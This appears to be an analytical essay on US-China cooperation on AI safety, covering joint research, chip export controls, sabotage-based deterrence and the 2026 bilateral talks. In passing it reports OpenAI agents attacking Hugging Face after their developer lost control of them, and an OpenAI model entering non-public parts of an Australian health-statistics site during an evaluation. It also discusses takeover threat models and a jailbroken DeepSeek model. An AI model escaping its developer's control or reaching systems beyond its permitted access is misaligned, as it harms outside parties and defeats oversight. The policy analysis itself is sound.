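China and the United States have both taken part in the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio leads it, and the British government has provided its staff. Bucknall and colleagues count 30 countries, including the United States and China, as participants in the interim version of May 2024. Chinese experts also contributed to the first full report. According to Singer and colleagues, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on its expert panel, Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Beijing-based Concordia AI helped to write it.

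The International AI Safety Report reviews published research, so governments can join without disclosing secrets. For the same reason, it can't settle questions where the best evidence is private, such as how much AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic. Politics can also weaken such a report. The United States backed the first full edition but declined to back the second, in February 2026, even though the experts' method had not changed.

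The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities lists what scientists should study next. More than 100 researchers drew up the first version at a conference in Singapore in April 2025. They came from American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and from universities including Tsinghua in Beijing. They sorted the open problems into assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, and controlling systems once they are in use. They also looked for research that competitors would share out of self-interest, as rival aircraft makers share safety information. A second edition followed in 2026. The consensus is a loose form of coordination because it commits nobody to fund the research, but it lets a laboratory in Beijing and one in California work on the same problem and compare their published results.

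Scientists collaborate much more closely than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety, though most of that work still has no foreign co-author.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety produce more statements than experiments. Participants at the 2024 Venice meeting identified verification as a topic for joint research. Andrew Yao, one of the main conveners, has also made the case at home, warning at a Shanghai conference in July 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Singer and colleagues credit years of such contacts with helping to create CnAISDA, but they suspect that the Chinese government backed it mostly to get a place in international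 discussions. By mid-2025, CnAISDA had not led to rigorous safety testing of Chinese frontier models.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

Any government that shares safety research risks also sharing methods that make AI more capable. The standard example, which Bucknall and colleagues cite, is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI do what people want. It did that, and it also turned clumsy text generators into products such as ChatGPT. If an American laboratory had shared the method with a Chinese one to improve safety, it would also have shared much of what made chatbots commercially successful.

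Whether joint safety research is worth sharing depends on whether it speeds up safety more than AI capabilities. Suppose, hypothetically, that capabilities advance by 12 units a year and safety by 6, so the gap between them widens by 6 a year. If a joint project raises safety progress to 9 and capability progress to 15, the gap still widens by 6 a year, and everyone reaches dangerous systems sooner. If it raises safety progress to 9 but capability progress only to 13, the gap widens by 4 a year.

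Cooperation can also expose weaknesses unrelated to building AI. Two countries can't seriously estimate what AI-driven cyberattacks would do to their power grids without describing those grids to each other. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials value safety talks for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who reads that has good reason to say less. Exposing weaknesses to a rival is hard even for two companies in the same city. In *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, but did not.

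Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of research by how much risk a state would take in sharing them with a rival:

| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
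| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluation methods | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the safest subject for joint research because they mostly write down what everybody already knows, such as what counts as an AI incident and who should hear about it. Verification research is nearly as safe because it deals with checking claims that a model's owner has already made, such as how much compute a training run used, and doesn't improve the model. A rival who helps design verification equipment might hide a back door in it, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing it in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

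Shared infrastructure is riskier because chips that members buy for safety experiments can also train weapons software. Evaluations are also riskier because testers need expert knowledge of the danger they are testing for. For example, a good test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent contains a lot of information about making one. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a compromise proposed by Canada's institute, in which evaluators would publish their aims and methods but withhold the most dangerous test questions and the techniques that defeat a model's safeguards.

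The risk ratings for evaluations now look too low. Models now learn partly from their own scored attempts at problems, so a hard test with automatic scoring is close to being training material. A state that gave its rival a thorough set of tests for AI research skills would help the rival train its models in those skills. The four areas also leave out alignment research, the research that people worried about takeover most want done.

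### What rivals shared during the Cold War and after

The United States once helped the Soviet Union make nuclear weapons safer by sharing information about permissive action links, which are locks that keep a nuclear weapon from going off until someone enters a code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. His officials wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, because a rogue Soviet officer could have killed millions of Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech. Bucknall and colleagues write that the Americans shared basic designs, and could do so because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The United States did not share the later locks, which are built deep into the warhead. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s,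 the Clinton administration refused.

Scientists at the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 of them first met in 1957, exchanged arguments rather than devices. In 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed using sealed, automatic earthquake detectors to police a ban on underground nuclear tests. Khrushchev offered to accept three on Soviet soil, but the two governments still couldn't agree on inspections. In 1964 American scientists began telling their Soviet colleagues that missile defences would only provoke the other side into building more missiles. The Soviet side found this strange at first. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting such defences, though historians can't say how much Pugwash contributed. Nobody brought weapon designs to the meetings, and the Soviet government decided which of its scientists could attend.

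Cooperation went much further after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The United States paid to move, guard and destroy Soviet weapons under a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. It supplied armoured blankets and railway wagons for transporting warheads, and its contractors helped cut up missiles, bombers and submarines. Scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories ran experiments together and improved security for plutonium. But Russia took its warheads apart without American observers. The United States also helped pay for a large storage site for bomb material at Mayak, in the Urals, but the two governments never agreed on how Americans could check its contents. Russia ended most of the cooperation in late 2014, after seizing Crimea. Russia had accepted the help when it was poor and no longer saw the United States as an enemy, and neither is true of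 China today.

Some AI safety techniques resemble the early locks. A procedure for keeping test agents from messaging one another or reaching the internet takes a few pages to explain and doesn't help anyone train a better model. OpenAI could have sent such a procedure to every Chinese developer after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and everyone would have been a little safer. Techniques for shaping a model's goals are more like the later locks, because they are part of how developers train the model. A government that shared them would have to reveal much more, and would also make a rival's AI more obedient to the rival.

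### Research without limits

A joint laboratory that trained frontier models could speed up the development it was meant to make safe. Unless its members closed their own projects, it would be one more competitor in the race. If they did close them, whoever governed the laboratory would control the most powerful AI in the world, with no rival developer to expose its mistakes. Leaks would be almost certain, since each member's scientists would see the others' methods every day.

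A laboratory that studied only published models would avoid most of these problems. The best open-weight models are only months behind the American frontier, so American and Chinese scientists could learn much from them about deception and loss of control without seeing each other's secrets. However, their findings would come late for the newest models, which companies use internally before anyone else can examine them.

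Joint research may also be too slow. The network of institutes completed its first guidance document in the summer of 2026, about 20 months after it was founded. In that time, the length of the tasks that AI can do grew about sevenfold if it doubles every seven months, or 32-fold if it doubles every four. The guidance is mostly about benchmarks, and the members have yet to agree on best practices for agents.

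Joint research that only partly succeeds could weaken the case for restraint. At the middle level of risk in the earlier race model, a state that races alone runs a 40 per cent risk of takeover and expects a payoff of 0.9, against 1 if both hold back, so neither gains by cheating. If joint research cuts that risk to 30 per cent, racing alone is worth 1.05, and each state would cheat even if it trusted the other to hold back. If both then race, and the risk is 40 per cent instead of 50, they are safer than in the old race but much less safe than if both had held back. Research that makes AI safer therefore clearly benefits states only if they were going to race anyway or also agree on limits.

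Research can make limits easier to agree on when it answers a question that is holding up negotiations. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate did not approve it, partly because officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In the summer of 1988, in the Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test at its own site. The Americans buried a cable near the bomb and measured how quickly the shock wave crushed and shortened it, which showed the size of the explosion but very little about the bomb's design. The Senate approved the treaty in September 1990.

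## Strategies that put rivalry first

Many people who take AI takeover seriously think the United States would be unwise to sign an AI treaty yet, or doubt that Washington and Beijing want one as much as Washington and Moscow wanted a nuclear testing treaty in 1988, when their scientists measured each other's tests. The Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention, and most of the tools for checking an AI agreement are unfinished, so a careful government could reasonably fear that a treaty would restrain only the side that kept it.

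These sceptics have three main alternatives. The United States could stay well ahead of China, democracies could form a bloc, or states could threaten to sabotage anyone who tries to dominate the world with AI.

### Keeping the lead

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) compares two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, it has left loopholes in the controls open, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese AI is spreading through poorer countries.

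Anthropic argues that a large lead would make AI safer. When a rival is close behind, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also considers Chinese developers less careful. By 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. When US government testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic competes with these developers, so such a lead would also benefit its business.

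The strategy relies on chips because they are what the United States can most easily withhold. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that chips and the tools for making them were the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. He admitted that China was ahead in other ways. In 2024, for example, it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, over ten times as much as the United States. But only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it is not allowed to sell them to China.

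Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It still licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200, a generation behind the company's Blackwell chips. Until November 2026, the rules covered shipping chips but not renting them out, so Chinese companies could train models on American chips in Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the rule that closed this gap on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that they know will provide more than the computing power of about 760 H100s to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

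Congress may go further and ban Blackwell chip sales to China for at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers were close to adding the ban to the annual defence bill.

### Whether chip controls work

The controls have limited China's supply of chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia's output that year to equal 23 million H100s. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor, and export controls make this memory hard to buy abroad. If Huawei can use only Chinese memory, its output could be around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

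It is less clear that the controls have held back Chinese models, which have trailed American models by only seven months on average. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese companies getting around the controls by smuggling chips, renting them abroad, and using thousands of fake accounts to train their own models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* supports the claim about smuggling. It estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute.

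Chinese engineers may also have learned to get more out of limited hardware. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) points out that DeepSeek built two of its best-known models with the H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules. The American lead should grow in 2027 as the new rule takes effect if leaks matter most, but it should change little if ingenuity does.

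The chip gap isn't entirely Washington's doing. Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese developers, especially start-ups, are short of capital as well as chips. Beijing has also discouraged some purchases. *Where Are They Now*, a sceptical commentary on the controls, quotes the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who said in April that Nvidia had sold China no H200 chips because the Chinese government had not let companies buy them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, buying three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 at the earliest.

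Anthropic's target of a 12 to 24 month lead is ambitious, since the largest American lead that Epoch AI has measured since 2023 was 14 months. Chip controls also affect only future training. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that the controls can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing the weights of a model it has already trained.

### Whether anyone would spend the lead on safety

A longer lead gives American companies time for safety work but doesn't require them to do it. The paper on 2028 recommends closing the loopholes in chip controls, punishing distillation and exporting more American AI. None of these measures would make a company delay releasing a model. American companies also put pressure on each other to hurry. Even if China stopped all AI development, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be competing for the same customers.

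The strategy makes more sense together with the limits Amodei proposed later in the year. He reasons that democracies can slow down by up to the length of their lead without falling behind, and a lead of 18 months would allow several waiting periods of 60 to 90 days. But President Trump has embraced the chip controls and rejected the slowdown, so for now the United States is trying to build a lead without a plan for using it on safety.

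Some critics doubt that a general "lead" in AI means much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the leader would be ahead in, by how much and for how long. A country might have the best model while its rival has more robots, factories and electricity. This is a fair objection to treating a few months' lead on a benchmark as military superiority. The objection is weaker if AI can soon do most research, because the leader might then also improve its weapons and factories faster.

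### A coalition of democracies

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes that democracies form a coalition to build AI together. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety rules, help each other approve new medicines faster and defend each other against AI-assisted attacks. They would also have to renounce AI-powered repression at home. The coalition would begin with close allies and admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world belonged.

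Amodei thinks this matters because a country three years behind in AI could be as helpless as medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Most governments would want to avoid that position, so they would have a strong reason to join.

The trade limits in the Montreal Protocol worked in a similar way, and the protocol eventually drew in every country, including China. But Amodei's coalition, unlike the protocol, would ask the Communist Party to give up methods of governing that help keep it in power. The offer might therefore win over Brazil or Malaysia but is very unlikely to win over Beijing. Amodei seems to expect this, since he writes that the coalition would also help democracies "contain and outcompete" regimes that remained repressive.

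The Toda Peace Institute replies that the dangers, including loss of control, extend beyond the coalition. Inspectors need access to the places where the risk is, but a coalition of allies gives them access only to its members. The institute points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections were meant for rivals as well as allies.

The reply is right about AI takeover in the long run, but the coalition would cover more of the danger than the reply suggests. Nearly all frontier development is in the United States, so a catastrophic loss of control over the next few years is most likely to happen inside the coalition. Common safety rules there would help everyone, including China. The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also gives only partial support to the institute's proposal for a process in the UN General Assembly. The treaty was open to nearly every state, but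 the United States and the Soviet Union had settled much of it before they presented identical drafts to the other negotiators in 1967.

The November chip rule shows how hard it may be to make such a coalition attractive, because potential members have so far seen more penalties than benefits. Singapore and Brazil, which Amodei might hope to recruit, now need American permission to buy advanced chips. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

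### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposes a strategy that relies on threats. A government that learns a rival is close to building an AI system that could dominate the world has a reason to stop the project, whether or not the rival can control the system. The government will be at the rival's mercy if the rival keeps control, and everyone may be at the mercy of the AI if the rival loses control.

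A state could respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with cyberattacks that quietly spoil training runs, then cut the power to data centres, and finally bomb them. If every major power expects this response, none will make such a bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think governments can make it stable by saying in advance what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities and allowing some inspection.

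The theory has one advantage over most proposals for cooperation, in that the two sides need not fear the same thing. Both would still be deterred if China threatened an American project because it feared American domination and the United States threatened a Chinese one because it feared a rogue AI.

Sabotage would have to work fairly often to deter racing, though. In the low-risk version of the earlier race model, a lone racer expects a payoff of 1.2, compared with 1 if both sides hold back. If successful sabotage cut the racer's payoff to 0.8, it would have to succeed more than half the time to make racing the worse choice. A sabotaged developer can also start again from copies of its weights kept elsewhere. Around 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran soon had more than before.

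The larger problem is knowing when to attack, since satellites can't show what a data centre is used for. If AI takes over AI research, the decisive work might happen in data centres that have been running for years. A government would have to choose between attacking what might be an ordinary commercial project and waiting until it was too late.

Deterrence by sabotage requires a country to strike first, on suspicion, whereas under nuclear deterrence a country can wait until it is attacked, because it can always retaliate. A Chinese missile that hit a data centre in Virginia would be an attack on a nuclear power, and American leaders might not believe that it was meant to prevent something worse.

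As Bauschard argues, an American lead could also make China more likely to act, because China would think it was running out of time. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were close to human-level AI. An attack on Taiwan's chip factories could damage the American project without an attack on the United States itself. Anthropic's target would make the time left to act seem even shorter. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, a 12-month lead means an eightfold difference in task length, and a 24-month lead means a 64-fold difference.

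Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present their stand-off partly as a description of how states would behave anyway. They are probably right that no great power would do nothing while a rival built something it expected to be decisive. That makes a stand-off likely but does little to make it stable. Governments would still need some of the inspections a treaty would require, so that they did not attack on a false alarm.

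### How bad a rival's victory would be

All three strategies depend on how bad a government thinks a rival's victory would be compared with AI takeover. Suppose an agreement would make takeover less likely but would also give the rival a chance to cheat and win. Whether to sign then depends on the size of each change and on how the government ranks the two disasters. The figures here are invented:

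| Chance of takeover falls by | Chance of a rival's victory rises by | Sign if a rival's victory would be less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10 points | 0.1 times as bad as takeover |
| 6 points | 10 points | 0.6 times as bad |
| 6 points | 2 points | 3 times as bad |

In the first case, almost anyone who fears the rival should refuse to sign. In the last, where good inspections leave little room for cheating, even a government that considers the rival's victory twice as bad as AI takeover should sign. Better verification can therefore settle some disputes over whether to sign, even between people who will never agree about how bad a Chinese or American victory would be.

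Someone who puts rivalry first has to believe that the rival's victory would be nearly as bad as AI takeover, that an agreement would reduce the risk of takeover only slightly, or that the rival would cheat and get away with it. Anthropic gives a serious reason for the first belief. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people can refuse. If AI did this work, a dictatorship might never fall, and permanence is a large part of what makes takeover bad.

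Supporters of an agreement have to believe that takeover is a substantial risk, that restraint would reduce it, and that either the rival couldn't easily cheat or people could recover from the rival's victory. History gives some support to the hope of recovery. Stalin and Mao both died, and their successors ruled less brutally. Neither had AI, but a human ruler who did would still have heirs who might change course, while an AI takeover that killed everyone would leave nobody to do so.

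Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape control and then assuming that Chinese AI would obey Beijing. This is not quite fair, because Amodei says in the quoted passage that Chinese projects would run alignment risks and, if they avoided those, could dominate democracies militarily. But Amodei also says that American companies are "carefully preventing" such risks, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face two months earlier.

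The comparison looks much the same from Beijing. A Chinese official who reads that democracies should contain and outcompete regimes like his own will probably expect an American victory to end the Communist Party's rule, and may consider that as bad as anything a rogue AI could do. A government in Brazil or Kenya that expected to be equally powerless whether the United States or China won would have more reason to worry about AI takeover.

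### Whether pressure leads to agreement

Anthropic argues that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. The Cold War provides evidence for and against this. The Baruch Plan failed while the United States had a monopoly on the bomb, and the two powers first limited their strategic missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But they agreed on the test ban in 1963, when the United States had several times as many warheads.

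The best historical case for pressure is the treaty that abolished medium-range nuclear missiles. In 1979 NATO announced that it would place new American missiles in Europe and offered to negotiate about the Soviet missiles already aimed there. When the American missiles arrived in 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. Talks resumed in 1985, and in 1987 both sides agreed to destroy all such missiles. The missiles in Europe gave the Americans something to trade, but it is hard to say how much would have happened without Gorbachev, who came to power the same month the talks resumed.

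Chip controls have not ended talks on AI so far. In October, China's commerce ministry protested when the United States told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the same statement asked Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule restricting that access. Yet three days after the United States announced the rule, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That agreement required little of either side, so it doesn't show whether China would accept a limit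 on its best models from a country trying to hold them back.

Concern for relations with China may weaken the controls more than the controls damage those relations. Officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

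The controls could help inspectors by collecting information that an international registry would also need. Tang reports that the November rule requires overseas data centres to identify their Chinese users and that a Senate bill would have the government track AI chips. But the controls also encourage China to make its own chips, in factories that no foreign inspector can enter.

The controls could work as NATO's missiles did only if the United States were willing to trade them away. It could offer China more chips in return for inspections of the data centres that used them, and China's shortage would give it a reason to consider the offer. Anthropic says a lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing, but in its paper it recommends only tighter controls and never says what China could do to have them relaxed. If Congress passes the ban on Blackwell sales, the president may be unable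 to offer China Nvidia's best chips for at least 18 months.

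## What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks about AI, set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and keep humans involved in major military decisions. The United States has not publicly offered China a trade that would limit AI development in both countries, such as chips in return for inspections. Agreements among larger groups of countries cover more subjects, but only one of them is a treaty, and China has not signed it.

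None of these agreements limits how capable an AI system may become. They differ in whether they bind governments, how precisely they define what governments must do, and whether others could detect a breach.

### Geneva and Lima

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, both sides acknowledged that AI brings serious risks, but they issued no joint statement and started no joint project. They said they wanted to continue, but they held no second round for two years.

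When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*). The promise is fairly specific, since it covers one decision about one kind of weapon. It was also easy to make, because the United States, Britain and France had promised much the same in 2022, and no government had said that it wanted a machine to start a nuclear war.

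Outsiders can't check the Lima promise, because nuclear command systems are among the best-kept secrets any state has. The promise also doesn't cover what happens before the decision. If an AI system reports incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond, the president still decides, but based on the system's report.

### The 2026 talks

The long break was due to end when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The two presidents agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). The agreement came two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack did not prompt it.

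The first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks between China and the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials meet often, which helps keep the dialogue going, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt the safety talks too. China similarly suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

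During his visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, Xi called for AI safeguards and Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). On the last day of the visit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government published its own list of results the next day, with AI as the seventh of eight items.

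The United States and China did not issue a joint text. The American wording below comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese wording from the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
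| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said the United States and China had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text doesn't use the term. The two texts mean the same thing for now, because the White House uses "super intelligence" for all AI. But if negotiators ever want to limit AI that far exceeds humans, the American side will have to find another name for it.

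After a later meeting, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether they were discussing machines that could outwit humanity or chatbots.

### What the incident channel would carry

The channel for AI incidents is the most practical result of the 2026 talks, and Bessent pressed for it in the days before Xi arrived. Berkowitz pointed out at the time that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to report or what a report should contain. Seven weeks later, public statements still didn't cover either point or name who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It cites Christopher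 LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

The Hugging Face attack shows how hard it is to set the threshold. One American company's agents had attacked another American company, so Washington could have argued that the attack did not concern China. A threshold based on economic damage would also have excluded the attack, because the damage was minimal. But a leading developer had lost control of its agents, and other governments would want to know that. A better threshold would cover any case in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and reaches computers outside the company, however little harm it does.

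A government also can't pass on a warning that it hasn't received. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly two days after noticing it, so Beijing could have read about it almost as soon as Washington could have sent a message. California's law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents give most network operators four hours. Unless Washington requires American companies to report faster, it may often learn of an incident too late to send a useful warning through the channel.

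The channel between Washington and Beijing also would not warn other countries. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia had the strongest claim to a warning, but it has no part in the arrangement.

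Suppose American AI agents escaped and broke into Chinese power companies. A quick message from Washington might persuade Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack. But a government that had ordered such an attack could send the same message and blame its AI. Technical records would make the message more believable, but they might reveal how the model worked. The two governments should agree on what evidence each would supply before the first crisis.

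Crisis calls also work only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China refused. In September 2026 the two countries' armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's list. A memorandum might make such refusals rarer, but it can't force a minister to take a call.

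### The November exchange and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November Bessent said he wanted the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's published summary lists neither subject. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

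It is doubtful whether the exchange due in November took place as a separate meeting. According to EconoTimes, the governments had not announced a date by 17 November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, and their officials may count that as the exchange, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. Neither government appears to have reported any other session by early December.

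In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and rejected global rules for AI, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control (Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026)). BigGo Finance reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but didn't say what these were. The only guardrail anyone has described in detail is military. AsiaOne reports that, according to Bessent, both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

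The Shenzhen understanding is far broader than the Lima promise, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also much vaguer. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. "Major" has no public definition, and "involved" could mean very little. An officer who approved 500 targets in an eight-hour shift would be involved in every strike but would have less than a minute to consider each one.

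Neither country had to change much to accept it. A Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Still, the two governments have at least said something to each other that they would not say in a larger group. At a conference in Spain in February 2026, both declined to sign a declaration on responsible military AI that about 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed.

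An AI system that tries to escape human control can do much more harm if people have already given it weapons. The Shenzhen understanding removes that opportunity by keeping humans in the chain of command, but it does not affect how capable or obedient the system is. Bessent treated the subject separately from competition, and said in the same interview that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

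### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments first discussed loss of control over AI together at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and mentioned problems of control. The declaration required only further discussion from them.

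The Seoul summit in May 2024 came closer to setting a limit than any other summit. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from Beijing, promised to publish thresholds beyond which the risks from a model would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In a separate statement, 27 countries and the European Union said that an AI system able to evade human oversight, for example by deception or by copying itself, could pose severe risks. They planned to have proposals for government thresholds ready for the next summit. China attended the summit but did not sign the statement.

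The next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds. The French hosts renamed it the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment, jobs and access to the technology. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

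By February 2026, when India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the main subject had become how poorer countries could share in AI's benefits. Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration that dealt mainly with access, skills and economic growth. The summit declarations had gained signatories as their safety commitments weakened. India had good reasons for this focus, since most of the world's people live in countries that have no frontier laboratory to restrain and that want better schools and clinics. But the New Delhi summit gave governments seeking limits on dangerous AI less to build on than the Seoul summit had.

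### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

The UN General Assembly has easily passed resolutions on AI when they required little. In 2024 it adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored, and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use AI, which the United States co-sponsored. In August 2025 it went further and created two bodies.

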